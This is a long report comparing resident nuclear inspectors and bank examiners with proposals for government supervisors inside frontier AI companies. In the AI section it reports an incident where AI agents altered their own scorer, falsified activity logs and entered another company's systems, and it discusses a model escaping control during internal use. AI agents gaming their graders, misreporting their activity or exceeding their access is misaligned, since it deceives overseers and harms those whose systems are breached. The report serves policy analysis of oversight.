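# Resident government inspectors at frontier AI companies

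## Resident inspectors at nuclear plants, from the 1970s to 2026

Under proposals for resident inspectors at frontier AI companies, a government would permanently station safety staff inside the companies that develop AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Advocates take the idea from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants and keeps its own inspectors at every operating one. The NRC has some fifty years of experience with the arrangement, including one very bad failure, though an AI company may or may not be enough like a reactor for the comparison to hold.

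A resident inspector works for a regulator and is permanently based at the site he or she inspects. The work is a form of supervision, meaning regulation by officials who may demand information at their discretion and act on what they find. A long-standing concern about supervision is regulatory capture, in which a regulator drifts towards serving the firms it regulates, either for material rewards, such as a later job, or because the two sides come to share an outlook. Resident inspectors are particularly exposed to the second risk because they spend every working day among the people they inspect. Congress raised this risk while the NRC was still setting up its programme.

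### From regional visits to a desk at the plant

Before 1978 the NRC inspected plants almost entirely from five regional offices. Inspectors usually visited an operating reactor about twice a month, for two to five days at a time (Greher, Thompson and Slider, 1980, *Report to Congress on the Resident Inspector Program*). They spent only about a quarter of their working hours at the plants and most of the rest on preparation and paperwork at the office, so the NRC had to rely on the operators' records for much of what it knew.

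In *NRC Inspection Alternatives*, Volgenau (1977), the NRC's director of inspection and enforcement, asked the agency's commissioners to introduce resident inspectors. He did not think the old system had failed. He held to the agency's doctrine that the operator is responsible for safety and that "safety cannot be inspected into a plant". Under that doctrine, safety comes from sound design, good people and good management, and the inspector checks that the operator's own controls are working. He expected residents to do the same job with more time and a better view of the plant. A trial between 1974 and 1976, with two inspectors living near four reactor sites, had already suggested that they could.

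Volgenau's staff costed five arrangements for 1981. The figures cover the whole inspection office.

| Arrangement | Staff | Cost ($ million) | Hours on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional offices only | 925 | 43.1 | 175,000 |
| Inspectors living near clusters of sites | 1,098 | 51.3 | 220,000 |
| Full-time inspectors at each site | 1,147 | 55.4 | 375,000 |
| Round-the-clock presence at operating reactors | 1,410 | 66.9 | 825,000 |
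| Full-time inspectors, plus one always in the control room | 1,784 | 80.5 | 1,320,000 |

He recommended full-time inspectors at each site. The NRC would spend about 30 percent more money, but it would more than double its hours at the plants and do eight times as much direct observation and measurement. Round-the-clock coverage would take more than 250 additional staff, and he doubted that highly qualified people would have enough to do on a night shift. Of the five options he compared, he thought the one he preferred also had the greatest possibility of inspectors losing their objectivity. Greher and colleagues later explained that this was because the plan usually put a single inspector at a site, who dealt with the operator every day but with nobody else from the agency. The NRC accepted the risk and proposed to reduce it by choosing mature inspectors, keeping them in touch with regional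 supervisors and limiting their time at any one plant.

President Carter asked for resident inspectors in April 1977, the commissioners approved them that June, and the money came in July 1978. A House committee worried that inspectors would lose some objectivity, which it called a "natural outgrowth" of daily contact, and doubted that one person could know enough to oversee a whole plant. It ordered the report that Greher and colleagues wrote.

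On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, had the worst accident in the history of US commercial nuclear power. The plant probably had no resident inspector. Greher and colleagues counted only 11 residents at operating plants at the end of December 1978, and the NRC was soon planning for 63 operating sites. The accident is therefore poor evidence on whether residents prevent accidents.

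In July 1979 the NRC's commissioners approved a minimum of two residents at most sites and three at sites with three reactors. The second inspector was to concentrate on observation, such as checking the positions of valves and switches and following a safety test from the calibration of the instruments to the return of the equipment to service. The second inspector would also keep the first company, and Greher and colleagues thought a colleague on site was the best protection against an inspector coming to identify with the plant's staff. By 1981, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, the NRC had residents at every operating plant.

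The NRC posted residents quickly, which caused staffing and training problems. Greher and colleagues estimated that most new inspectors needed 18 to 24 months of training before they could serve as the senior resident at a site, and every senior resident the NRC posted left a gap in a regional office. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned against sending underqualified people in *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979). It noted that residents bound for pressurized water reactors trained only on a simulator of a Westinghouse design, even if another company had built their plant.

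### The job and its limits

The NRC had about 150 residents in December 2022, with at least two at each plant and some at fuel factories and construction sites. On an ordinary day, a resident visits the control room, reads the operators' logbook, watches them work, walks through parts of the plant and observes a test or a repair. Residents also read the operator's internal fault reports to check whether the faults have been fixed, and take safety complaints from employees. They can go anywhere in the plant without an escort. GAO saw this as useful because staff cannot prepare for the arrival of an inspector who is based at the plant, so surprise visits from the regional office are mostly unnecessary.

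Greher and colleagues found that the first residents spent 95 percent of their time on site but only about half of it inspecting. They spent the rest writing reports, answering requests from other NRC offices and running their own small office. The share spent inspecting was still more than double that of regional inspectors. Residents mostly work the day shift, with spot checks on the others, and live close enough to come in when something goes wrong. GAO estimated that round-the-clock coverage would take five or six inspectors per plant.

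A resident is also a generalist. The regional office sends specialists in welding, radiation protection or security, and it can compare plants in a way that an inspector at a single site cannot. Since April 2000 the NRC has run a fixed "baseline" of inspections at every reactor, which residents and regional staff share. The NRC grades the findings by their importance to safety and adds inspections when a finding is of more than low significance.

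Residents have little power themselves. They report problems to the operator and to NRC management, and the agency decides whether to enforce. In 1979 GAO asked NRC officials what a resident should do if, during an accident, they saw an open safety valve that should be closed. Some said the resident should only observe, while others wanted the resident to do more. No one the auditors consulted thought a resident should ever take over the controls. The agency issues any order to shut a reactor down. Residents do produce a public record through inspection reports, which at Davis-Besse, in Ohio, covered about six weeks each. The NRC (2000) report for 16 August to 30 September of that year lists the plant's two residents, an inspector borrowed from another plant, and the branch chief who approved the report.

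To protect residents' independence, the NRC limits them to seven years at a plant, discourages them from going to social events that plant employees attend, and requires them to disclose any earlier relationship with plant staff or contractors. The original code restricted private life more. GAO wrote that an inspector had to be careful about which clubs his wife joined and who his children's best friends were, even though plant employees might be the only people in town with similar interests. GAO thought the code was necessary, but expected it to make recruitment harder and doubted that it would be enough. It wrote that an inspector who has watched over a plant for years may start defending it against outsiders, because anyone who questions the plant also questions his judgement.

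### Davis-Besse

On 5 March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse were repairing a cracked nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel when the nozzle tipped sideways. Boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel that should have held it in place. The cavity had a surface area of 20 to 30 square inches and went through the lid to a thin stainless-steel lining. The lining was not designed to hold the reactor's pressure, but it had been doing so until the plant shut down for refuelling.

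The cooling water in reactors of this type contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. When the water leaks through a crack, it flashes to steam and leaves the acid behind. Dry crystals do little harm, but acid in solution can corrode steel at around four inches a year, even when the leak is too small for the plant's instruments to measure. If the lining had given way, the reactor would have begun to lose its coolant.

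The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, written by agency staff, shows that the agency's inspectors had seen a good deal of evidence of the problem. In 1999, five consecutive reports by the resident inspectors discussed leaking coolant. Filters in the radiation monitors kept clogging with a dark dust that turned out to be mostly iron oxide, which meant that steel was rusting somewhere inside the containment building. The last of the five reports recorded that the source was still unknown and that the operator, FirstEnergy, would look for it at the next refuelling. The NRC never checked whether the company had looked properly.

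At that refuelling, in spring 2000, the senior resident learned that there was boric acid on the vessel lid. FirstEnergy's report described red and brown deposits up to an inch and a half thick, about 15 gallons in all, and included photographs. GAO (2004) reprinted a picture of the rust and acid as the resident inspector had seen it. He told the task force that he remembered white crystals, but not a large amount, and he was not certain which of the operator's reports he had read. He did not follow up or tell his supervisor. He trusted FirstEnergy to deal with it, partly because of a special inspection he had carried out the year before, after boric acid corroded the nuts on a valve. That inspection had given him a good opinion of the company's corrosion programme.

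This looks like the shared outlook that GAO had worried about in 1979. An inspector had vouched for a programme and then relied on his own verdict. But people from outside the plant did no better than the residents, because everyone was working from the same mistaken assumption. In 1993 the industry had concluded, and the NRC had agreed, that routine checks would catch a leak of this kind long before it did serious damage. The regional branch chief also found the operator's explanations plausible. A visiting inspector watched tests on the vessel lid in the same week that FirstEnergy filmed the deposits, and remembered nothing odd.

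The NRC task force attributed much of the rest to thin staffing. Davis-Besse had a good reputation, so the regional office focused on plants in worse trouble. The plant had only one resident for about a year from November 1998. In 1999, as the clogging grew much worse, it received 1,422 hours of inspection, compared with an average of 2,558 for single-reactor sites in the region. Two residents in succession arrived before they had qualified as reactor inspectors, and none of the inspectors the task force interviewed had training in boric acid corrosion. NRC guidance called for a senior manager from the division that supervised the residents to visit at least every two years, partly to check the residents' objectivity. No such manager visited between July 1999 and February 2002.

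The NRC's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, blamed people above the resident inspector. Bell (2004), in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*, wrote that the resident reported adverse conditions to his regional manager, but that the information never reached the other managers who should have evaluated it. This account and the task force's probably concern different things, though they seem to contradict each other. Bell also wrote that better-informed inspectors would have understood the operator's report on the lid and brought it to the region's attention, which implies that they had not. On this reading, the resident passed on some symptoms of the leak but missed the decisive one, and headquarters did not tell him what it knew about corrosion.

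The NRC had one more chance to catch the damage in 2001, when another plant found dangerous cracks in similar nozzles. It asked the most susceptible plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year, but FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its spring refuelling. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor down, then let it run until 16 February 2002. According to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*, the Inspector General concluded that the staff had agreed to the delay largely out of concern for the cost to FirstEnergy. Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*, replied for the commissioners, who unanimously accepted one of the five findings in part and called the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". The task force did not settle the dispute, but it found that the staff had documented their reasons for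 the delay poorly, whereas the draft order had set out a detailed case for shutting down. If the Inspector General was right, an operator's finances swayed officials who did not work at the plant, which rules about where residents live and whom they befriend do not address.

The task force made 51 recommendations, including minimum staffing for resident posts and training in keeping "a questioning attitude". Senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. A later episode at the same plant shows the value of having inspectors on site. In February 2007 the NRC learned from its residents that FirstEnergy had commissioned a new analysis of the damage for an insurance dispute. The consultants had concluded that the cavity could have formed within weeks, far faster than FirstEnergy had told the NRC.

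### Evidence of effect, and changes since 2025

Cases like these do not measure how much residents improve safety. In 1979 GAO complained that the NRC had no definitive way to measure how well its inspections worked, and had to judge the new programme largely from interviews. Greher and colleagues reported that operators liked having residents and thought they might reassure the public, but would not say that residents made plants safer. The NRC hired a contractor to evaluate the first two years. The NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* now states that residents "have directly contributed to plant safety", which is the agency's assessment of its own staff. A clean test would now be hard to construct, since every operating plant has had residents since 1981, leaving no comparison group.

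On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on reform of the NRC. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, argue that such measures reduce the independence of nuclear regulators and press them to relax long-established radiation standards, in part to supply electricity for AI. Their concern is the agency as a whole and its relation to the government. Rules such as the seven-year limit and the ban on barbecues protect inspectors from the operator's influence, but not from political direction.

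Press reports have also described NRC plans to greatly cut the time its staff spend on safety and emergency inspections and to rely more on the industry to check itself. Inspection hours are at least as important to watch as the number of resident posts, because in 1999 Davis-Besse still had its resident inspector but got little more than half the usual amount of inspection.

The INSPECT Act, which Representative Mike Levin introduced on 29 July 2025, would extend the programme to commercial plants that have shut down. It would keep a full-time inspector at each plant until the owner had moved all the used fuel from the cooling pools into dry storage. If work stopped, the NRC could send the inspector elsewhere until it resumed. The unofficial tracker congress.wiki shows no progress on the bill since its introduction.

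## Resident bank examiners and the problem of regulatory capture

Banking is another US industry in which government staff work permanently inside some of the companies they oversee. Unlike the NRC, bank supervisors have tried two arrangements, with some examiners working in the bank and others in a government office. Supervisors have also argued for years, partly in public, about whether examiners come to side with the banks.

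### Inside and alongside the largest banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, charters and examines national banks. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises the holding companies that own them, so a large banking group has both as supervisors. In March 2018 the OCC had about 720 examiners for 20 large banks, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019). Each bank had its own team under an examiner-in-charge, based either in an OCC office or in the bank itself. The law requires a full on-site examination at least once a year. The teams carry it out as a series of narrower examinations, each on a single product or risk.

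*Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes the equivalent teams at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In 2014 each of the largest firms had 8 to 21 staff assigned to it, with an average of 12, plus about nine specialists in particular risks. Most of the work is "continuous monitoring". The team receives daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly internal reports and may ask for any other document the firm produces. Its head meets the chief executive and the board, while the analysts meet more junior managers. They often ask several people the same question, since inconsistent answers can point to a problem.

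When something looks wrong, the team investigates more closely, sometimes through a formal examination in which it tests individual transactions. It also takes part in horizontal examinations, which cover one issue across several firms. Routine monitoring and miscellaneous work took up about 60 percent of the staff time spent on the largest firms in 2014. As at the NRC, the firm remains responsible for managing its risks, and supervisors mainly check that it has sound ways of doing so.

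For years these teams worked in space the banks provided, spending about 90 percent of their hours on site. By 2014 that had fallen to about 55 percent, because the New York Fed was moving them to its own offices. Examiners could by then reach the banks' computer systems remotely, and the Fed wanted them to share more information with each other and be more independent. British bank supervisors work mostly off site.

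The OCC also nearly moved its resident examiners out of the biggest banks. A team of international regulators, invited by the Comptroller at the time, recommended the move in 2013, American Banker reported. In 2017 a new Comptroller, the former banker Joseph Otting, called the plan impractical and dropped it in his second week, according to American Banker. PYMNTS's *Otting Reverses Policy And Lets Bank Examiners Stay* attributed the reversal to the cost of separate offices. Senate Democrats objected that examiners inside the banks would sympathize with the executives they police, according to BloombergQuint's *Trump Watchdog's Reversal on Bank Oversight Ripped by Democrats*. GAO later found that the OCC's risk managers had never formally analysed how the decision affected the risk of capture.

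The public also sees less of bank examiners' work than of nuclear residents' work. The NRC publishes its inspection reports. An OCC examiner who finds a significant weakness usually sends the bank's board a "Matter Requiring Attention", which stays confidential. The OCC publishes only formal enforcement actions, which it reserves for the most severe problems. Confidentiality encourages banks to be candid and keeps published criticism from frightening depositors into withdrawing their money.

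### Jobs, outlook and missing records

Material capture at least leaves evidence, such as the date and salary of a job offer. GAO found that between 2015 and 2017, 86 OCC employees declared that they were leaving for a bank or a bank's parent company. Of these, 59 had heard about the job through personal connections or from bank officials. When examiners leave for a bank they recently examined, a colleague is supposed to review the examiner's work for signs of favouritism. The OCC did 16 such reviews in those years, and one found a possible ethics violation. In three other cases, it skipped the review even though the employee had recently worked on matters involving the new employer.

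Cultural capture is harder to see, because nobody has to offer regulators anything and they may sincerely believe they are acting independently. James Kwak, a law professor, argued in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2013) that regulators tend to adopt the views of people they identify with, people they see as higher in status, and people they know socially. Stationing examiners at a bank mainly affects whom they know socially, though it could affect all three. Peter Wills warns in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that supervisors are most likely to become deferential when the firms they oversee can pay far more than the government.

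Discretion makes both kinds of capture harder to detect. No rule specifies exactly when a weakness deserves a warning, so a lenient decision can look just like a sensible one. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from comparing decisions. Unlike most outsiders, GAO was able to read the files of three OCC examinations. In two of them, examiners had proposed warnings that did not appear in the final letter to the bank, and GAO could find no record of the team's deliberations. One letter had reached its ninth draft, but OCC policy required staff to delete the previous eight. Examiners also told GAO that bankers sometimes bypassed them and spoke to senior OCC managers, who did not have to keep a record of the conversation. Some bankers had a financial reason to do this because they earned bonuses for avoiding supervisory actions.

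The OCC replied that talking to banks is an essential part of supervision and that keeping more records would leave less time for examinations. It disagreed with five of GAO's nine recommendations. The Federal Reserve already did some of what GAO wanted. For instance, one of its regional banks had a scribe record disagreements when staff met to discuss their findings. GAO did not identify a captured decision in the three OCC files it reviewed, but the files were not a representative sample and the OCC's records were not detailed enough to rule one out.

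### Examiners who knew

After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, the president of the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009), based on interviews with staff, described too much deference to banks and a fear of speaking up. One employee reported seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Supervisory teams were then spending nearly all their time at the banks, which fits the theory that working on site leads to capture. But Beim also blamed the Fed's insistence on consensus, which could persist even if the teams worked elsewhere.

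He urged the Fed to hire people who would speak up. The New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, in the autumn of 2011 and assigned her to Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, refused to change that finding, and lost her job after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* reported on in 2014. In one recording, examiners gently question Goldman about a deal that had troubled them. Afterwards, one of them worries that pressing harder would discourage the bank from disclosing such deals in future. The New York Fed denied that it had fired Segarra for her findings, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. The recordings come from one examiner at one bank, but they are unusually direct evidence of how examiners defer to banks, and they suggest that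 the pressure on Segarra came from within the New York Fed.

At Wells Fargo, staff under pressure to meet sales targets opened about two million accounts that customers may not have authorized. The OCC reviewed its own performance in *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017). In January 2010, its examiner-in-charge met a senior executive to discuss 700 whistleblower complaints about employees gaming the bank's incentive schemes. The review found no evidence that examiners then looked for the root cause or made the bank do so. The OCC took public action only in 2016.

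When Silicon Valley Bank failed in a depositor run in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks. The *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), led by Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and were too slow to make it fix the problems they found. Before the 2007–2009 crisis, too, supervisors had found underlying risks at big banks but did not always act on them (GAO 2019).

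In these cases, as at Davis-Besse in 1999, supervisors already had important warning signs, so stationing examiners on site permanently would not have fixed the problem. The failures do not prove capture, because an examiner who is overworked, cautious or badly managed may also let a bank delay fixing its problems.

### What researchers have measured

The best evidence that examination matters comes from 1983, when the office that supervised savings and loan associations in five southern and south-western states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Only 11 of its 48 supervisory staff went with it, and the number of examinations fell by about a third within a year. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) compares the associations in those states with similar ones elsewhere. The associations that received less scrutiny took more risks, and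 their failures cost more. Since the move had nothing to do with how risky they already were, the comparison is fairly good evidence that less supervision caused the change. However, the study measures the effect of the amount of supervision and provides little evidence about where examiners should sit.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared how federal and state examiners treated the same banks, using the fixed schedule on which they take turns examining many state-chartered banks. Federal examiners were tougher, downgrading banks about twice as often as state examiners did. Banks failed more often where the state regulator was more lenient relative to the federal one. The study found little sign that the hope of a job in banking explained the difference between examiners, and put more weight on state agencies' concern for the local economy and on differences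 in resources. Who employs the examiner evidently makes a difference, but both sets of examiners were visitors, so this study does not test residence either.

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca et al., 2014) traces regulators' careers through published CVs. More people moved from regulators to private firms during periods of intense enforcement, the opposite of what one would expect if examiners commonly traded leniency for jobs. The paper suggests that banks are mostly paying for knowledge of the rules. This is somewhat reassuring about material capture, but data on a whole labour market cannot show whether a particular examiner went easy on a future employer, or whether examiners came to share the banks' outlook.

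None of the three compares examiners stationed at a bank with equally good examiners who are not. It would be hard to use the New York Fed's move to isolate the effect of examiners' location, because the Fed reorganized its teams and added specialists at about the same time.

### Remedies and their costs

Wills's *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* lists the fairly standard defences against capture, beginning with moving supervisors to another institution at least every five years. The Federal Reserve applies a five-year limit to everyone on its firm teams. The heads of the New York teams have stayed an average of only 2.3 years, which is not long to learn how a global bank works, and much of what they learn leaves with them. The OCC moves its examiners-in-charge every five years and its team leads every ten, but a team lead can comply by switching subjects at the same bank.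 In 2018 the policy covered less than a quarter of the OCC's large-bank staff, because a union agreement governed the rest.

Moving examiners off site reduces their daily social contact with bank staff and makes it easier to compare banks, but the agency has to pay for offices and examiners lose some of the casual conversation that reveals problems. A longer cooling-off period before supervisors may work for a bank they oversaw would reduce the temptation of a job there. US law now bars senior examiners from taking pay from such a bank for one year after leaving the agency, and Wills suggests several years. GAO cautions that too many limits on people's careers will shrink the talent pool, which is a problem for an agency that already pays less than the industry.

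Horizontal examinations can expose a team that has become used to its own bank's bad habits, and can find risks that many banks share. But they need a lot of coordination and take staff away from problems particular to one bank. Overlap between agencies makes capture harder because a bank has to win over more than one of them, but it also duplicates work and gives each agency an excuse to wait for another. In one file GAO read, the examiners' proposed warning was dropped after they noted that another federal regulator planned to look at the issue later that year.

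Wills also lists peer review by outside organizations. Reviewers need access to confidential material, and the agency can ignore them. The OCC reported in December 2016 that it had addressed every recommendation from its 2013 review, and about a year later Otting abandoned the plan to move examiners out.

The remaining suggestions are to hire people who think differently and to give someone the job of devil's advocate. Both measures slow decisions down and cause friction, and the devil's advocate can become a formality. Segarra's case suggests that hiring dissenters will achieve little unless they are protected from their own managers.

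### Lighter supervision since 2025

In November 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) told its examiners to concentrate on "material financial risks". Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor as vice chair for supervision, said the aim was to sharpen supervision, not narrow it. Sweet (2025) reported that banking trade groups praised the change and Barr criticized it. Bowman also planned to cut the supervision and regulation staff by about 30 percent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fed Says Bank Supervisors Should Focus on Material Risk in Exams* (2025). KPMG (2025) noted that the new principles require examiners to rely on a bank's primary supervisor "to the maximum extent possible". This reduces duplication but gives up part of the protection that overlapping agencies provide.

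The OCC moved in the same direction. In February 2026 the Comptroller, Jonathan Gould, told bank chief executives that the agency was reviewing its outstanding confidential warnings against the new standard, according to Bloomberg Law's *OCC Joins Fed Push to Trim Supervisory Red Flags Issued to Banks* (2026). In August the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, raised the threshold for warnings and enforcement actions and told examiners to pay less attention to process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*.

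Both sides can cite the failure of Silicon Valley Bank. Many of its open findings concerned governance and risk management, which examiners may now find harder to pursue. But supervisors had listed 31 findings and still acted too slowly on the few that mattered most. Political appointees made these changes, and the rotation and cooling-off periods that protect examiners from banks' influence do not protect them from instructions from their own agency.

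Where examiners work is changing too. In July 2026 the bank regulators restricted the sending and storage of highly sensitive examination data, and offered on-site review as an alternative (Sanneh, 2026, *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*). This gives examiners a security reason to work on site. But in September Gould announced limits on the number of days they may spend at the banks they oversee (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*). In November he promised to "double down" on his changes to supervision over the next two years (Newsroom America, 2026, *OCC's Gould Vows to 'Double Down' on Deregulation*).

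## Proposals for government inspectors inside AI companies, 2023 to early 2026

Early proposals for regulating frontier AI companies dealt mostly with what officials should be able to find out and forbid, and included little about where they should work. In 2023 Markus Anderljung and co-authors called for safety standards and suggested a supervisory authority to enforce them. The authority might demand information, order audits, fine companies and, in the worst cases, revoke a licence. It might also investigate on company premises, though they did not propose permanent inspectors. They thought licences suited only the most dangerous work, and noted that a licence to release a model could come too late, since thieves might steal the model during development or the company might already be using it internally.

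### From liaisons to supervisors

In an August 2024 essay, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke describe thirteen sets of policy levers for "soft nationalization", meaning growing government control over private companies without taking ownership of them. The set on oversight ranges from monitoring data, through inspections, to "permanent government liaisons" with broad access inside AI companies, for which they cite the NRC's residents. Levers that would give the government a role in running a company, such as board seats and government-approved executives, are in a separate set on management. Another set covers buying shares, up to a full takeover. When a reader objected that some of the milder levers hardly amount to nationalization, one of the two writers agreed, particularly about monitoring and oversight.

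Cheng and Katzke were predicting what the US government might do, not recommending it. In one of their scenarios, China and Saudi Arabia hire away American researchers in 2027 with salaries in the tens of millions of dollars. The US government restricts where key researchers may travel and work, and the liaisons' first task is to identify those researchers. Resident nuclear inspectors have no similar task. A government could use a permanent post inside a company for many purposes besides safety.

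In March 2025 Wills set out a fuller system. A law would require companies to accept supervision before training a model above some threshold of computing power. Supervisors would start with regular reports on safety measures and test results, and could also read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview staff at any level. At first they might mainly pass good practice from one company to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a deployment, order changes to it, reverse it or, in an extreme case, revoke the company's licence.

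This would let a government start supervising companies before it knew what rules to write. But companies might not know what would satisfy the supervisor, and Wills accepts that officials could use their discretion arbitrarily. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* therefore reserves supervision for cases where no other kind of regulation would work and the goal is important enough to justify the risk.

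Regulation based on a computing-power threshold may miss some of the models that matter. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. They would instead regulate companies, for instance any that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Some dangers come from a company's conduct rather than its models, such as guarding a powerful algorithm badly or quietly abolishing an internal safety check. Inspectors might notice these problems, but testing the finished model would not reveal them. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention continuous, nuclear-style inspection as the strict end of the range of possible rules, without endorsing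 it.

Michael Bennett builds on Wills and proposes dedicated continuous supervision, in which a team assigned to one company watches it all the time. The team would read frequent reports, receive automated data from the company's own monitoring systems, meet staff from the board down, and occasionally examine one question in depth. It might want records of a model's written reasoning, versions of the model without the usual safeguards, and sometimes white-box access, which means access to the model's internal workings as well as its outputs.

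Bennett makes the most detailed case for intensive supervision, but he doubts that the team needs to be on site permanently. He expects AI supervision to be more like financial supervision, which can be done almost entirely remotely, than nuclear inspection, where there is physical equipment to look at. Supervisors would go to the company for white-box tests and could do most other work elsewhere.

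### Bennett's five conditions

Bennett finds supervision this intensive only in nuclear power and finance, and argues that AI shares the features that justify it there. He warns that political history, as well as good reasons, may partly explain why those industries are supervised so closely.

Bennett begins with gaming, in which companies learn to satisfy a fixed test while ignoring its purpose. It is harder to prepare for a supervisor who can ask for anything. Bennett is not sure what makes an industry prone to gaming, but the money at stake gives AI companies a motive. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that companies could do it by keeping models just below a regulatory threshold. AI systems can also game tests. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, altered the scorer that graded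 them and falsified their activity logs, which would have misled any inspector who relied on them.

His second condition is complexity. Large banks are so intricate that supervisors need years to understand one, and frontier AI companies are probably similar. But much of the difficulty in AI lies in the models, which even their makers understand poorly. Inspectors could learn how a company makes decisions and which tests it tends to skip, but more time there would not teach them what nobody at the company knows about its models.

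Bennett also argues that periodic examinations suit industries that change slowly, but AI changes very fast. Leicht notes in *Send Them In* that a week after GPT-6 Astra surprised its new users, OpenAI revealed that it was already using a better model internally. Continuous supervision would help, but only if the supervisors recognized what they saw. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorized traffic from the company's agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Inspectors at Davis-Besse similarly saw rust in the plant's filters without recognizing what it meant.

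Supervision on this scale is expensive, so it is justified only if the risks are large enough. Bennett assumes, without trying to prove it, that the risks from AI are at least comparable to those from finance and nuclear power. Wills described many of the risks, especially the most serious, as speculative for now, which was a reason to monitor them before imposing strict rules. The OpenAI incident, in which agents also got into parts of another company's systems, makes loss of control less speculative, but it does not show how much damage a worse incident would do. Whether the risks are large enough is the condition people are most likely to disagree about.

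The last condition, a small number of companies, is the easiest to check. The US has 54 nuclear plants, and the Federal Reserve applies its fullest supervision to eight banking groups. Bennett counts three to six US companies at the AI frontier, and Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten. The number may grow as capabilities become cheaper to reproduce, in which case Bennett suggests lighter supervision for smaller companies. RAND, a research organization that studied seven US security regimes, warns that overly strict requirements could create barriers for small firms. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that there is then no company for a supervisor to sit inside.

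Unlike nuclear power and banking, AI has no agreed measure of risk. Nuclear engineers estimate core damage frequency, the expected rate of accidents that damage a reactor's fuel. Banks calculate value at risk, an estimate of how much they could lose over a set period at a given probability. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* says there is no settled science for assessing frontier models. Bennett accepts this and thinks it strengthens the case for supervision, because detailed rules would be even harder to get right.

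He is probably right about the rules, but the inspectors would still be in a weak position. An NRC resident can check a valve against the written procedure, and the agency can grade the finding by its importance to safety. An AI inspector would often have only personal judgement to set against that of the company, which would have more experts. Without an agreed measure, outsiders would also struggle to tell a captured inspector from a reasonable one.

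### Staffing and a model in internal use

Bennett cites Federal Reserve teams of 15 to 20 people at each of the eight largest banking groups. At that rate, three AI companies would need 45 to 60 supervisors and six would need 90 to 120, fewer than the roughly 150 resident inspectors the NRC had in 2022. The estimate leaves out managers and specialists at headquarters. It also doesn't cover nights and weekends, when training runs and AI agents continue to run. At GAO's rate of five or six inspectors for round-the-clock coverage, it would take 30 to 36 people to keep one on duty at each of six companies.

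The cost would be small by the industry's standards. At $1 million per supervisor a year, which is a high estimate, a team of 20 would cost $20 million a year, or 2 percent of the annual research spending at which Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law starts to apply.

The benefit of continuous supervision is clearest when a company uses a model before releasing it. Suppose a company finishes training a model in March, uses it to write code and run experiments for the next model, and plans to release it in September. Government testers who examine models shortly before release might first see it in August, after the company has used it for five months to help build its successor. Bennett thinks the most serious future risks are likely to come from this kind of internal use. The model could undermine the safety of later models or copy itself outside the company's control, and thieves could steal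 it.

A supervisor assigned to the company could find out in March, from a routine meeting or a jump in the computing power used for internal work. She would ask for the company's risk assessment, and ask who approved the decision and whether the model could start training runs without a person's permission. If one of the safety results looked surprisingly good, she might try to reproduce it on the company's machines. She would then report any problem to the company and her agency, and the agency could ask the company to restrict the model until it had fixed the problem.

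The agency's power to insist would depend on how the law defined deployment. If the definition covered only release to customers, the supervisor could watch the whole episode but would have no power to stop it. Wills wants supervisors to oversee non-public deployments too, so the law should cover them explicitly. Even then, the power to undo a deployment would be less useful here than after a public release, because shutting down the model would not remove its work from the next model.

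### Employers, powers and funding

Two proposals from later in 2026 differ on who would employ the inspectors. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) would place American inspectors in Chinese AI companies, and Chinese inspectors in American ones, to check that both countries were keeping to an agreed slowdown. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an independent team in each company with the power to halt a short, published list of actions, such as starting a training run above a stated size. The team could start under a contract with the company, though they think it would need legislation to last.

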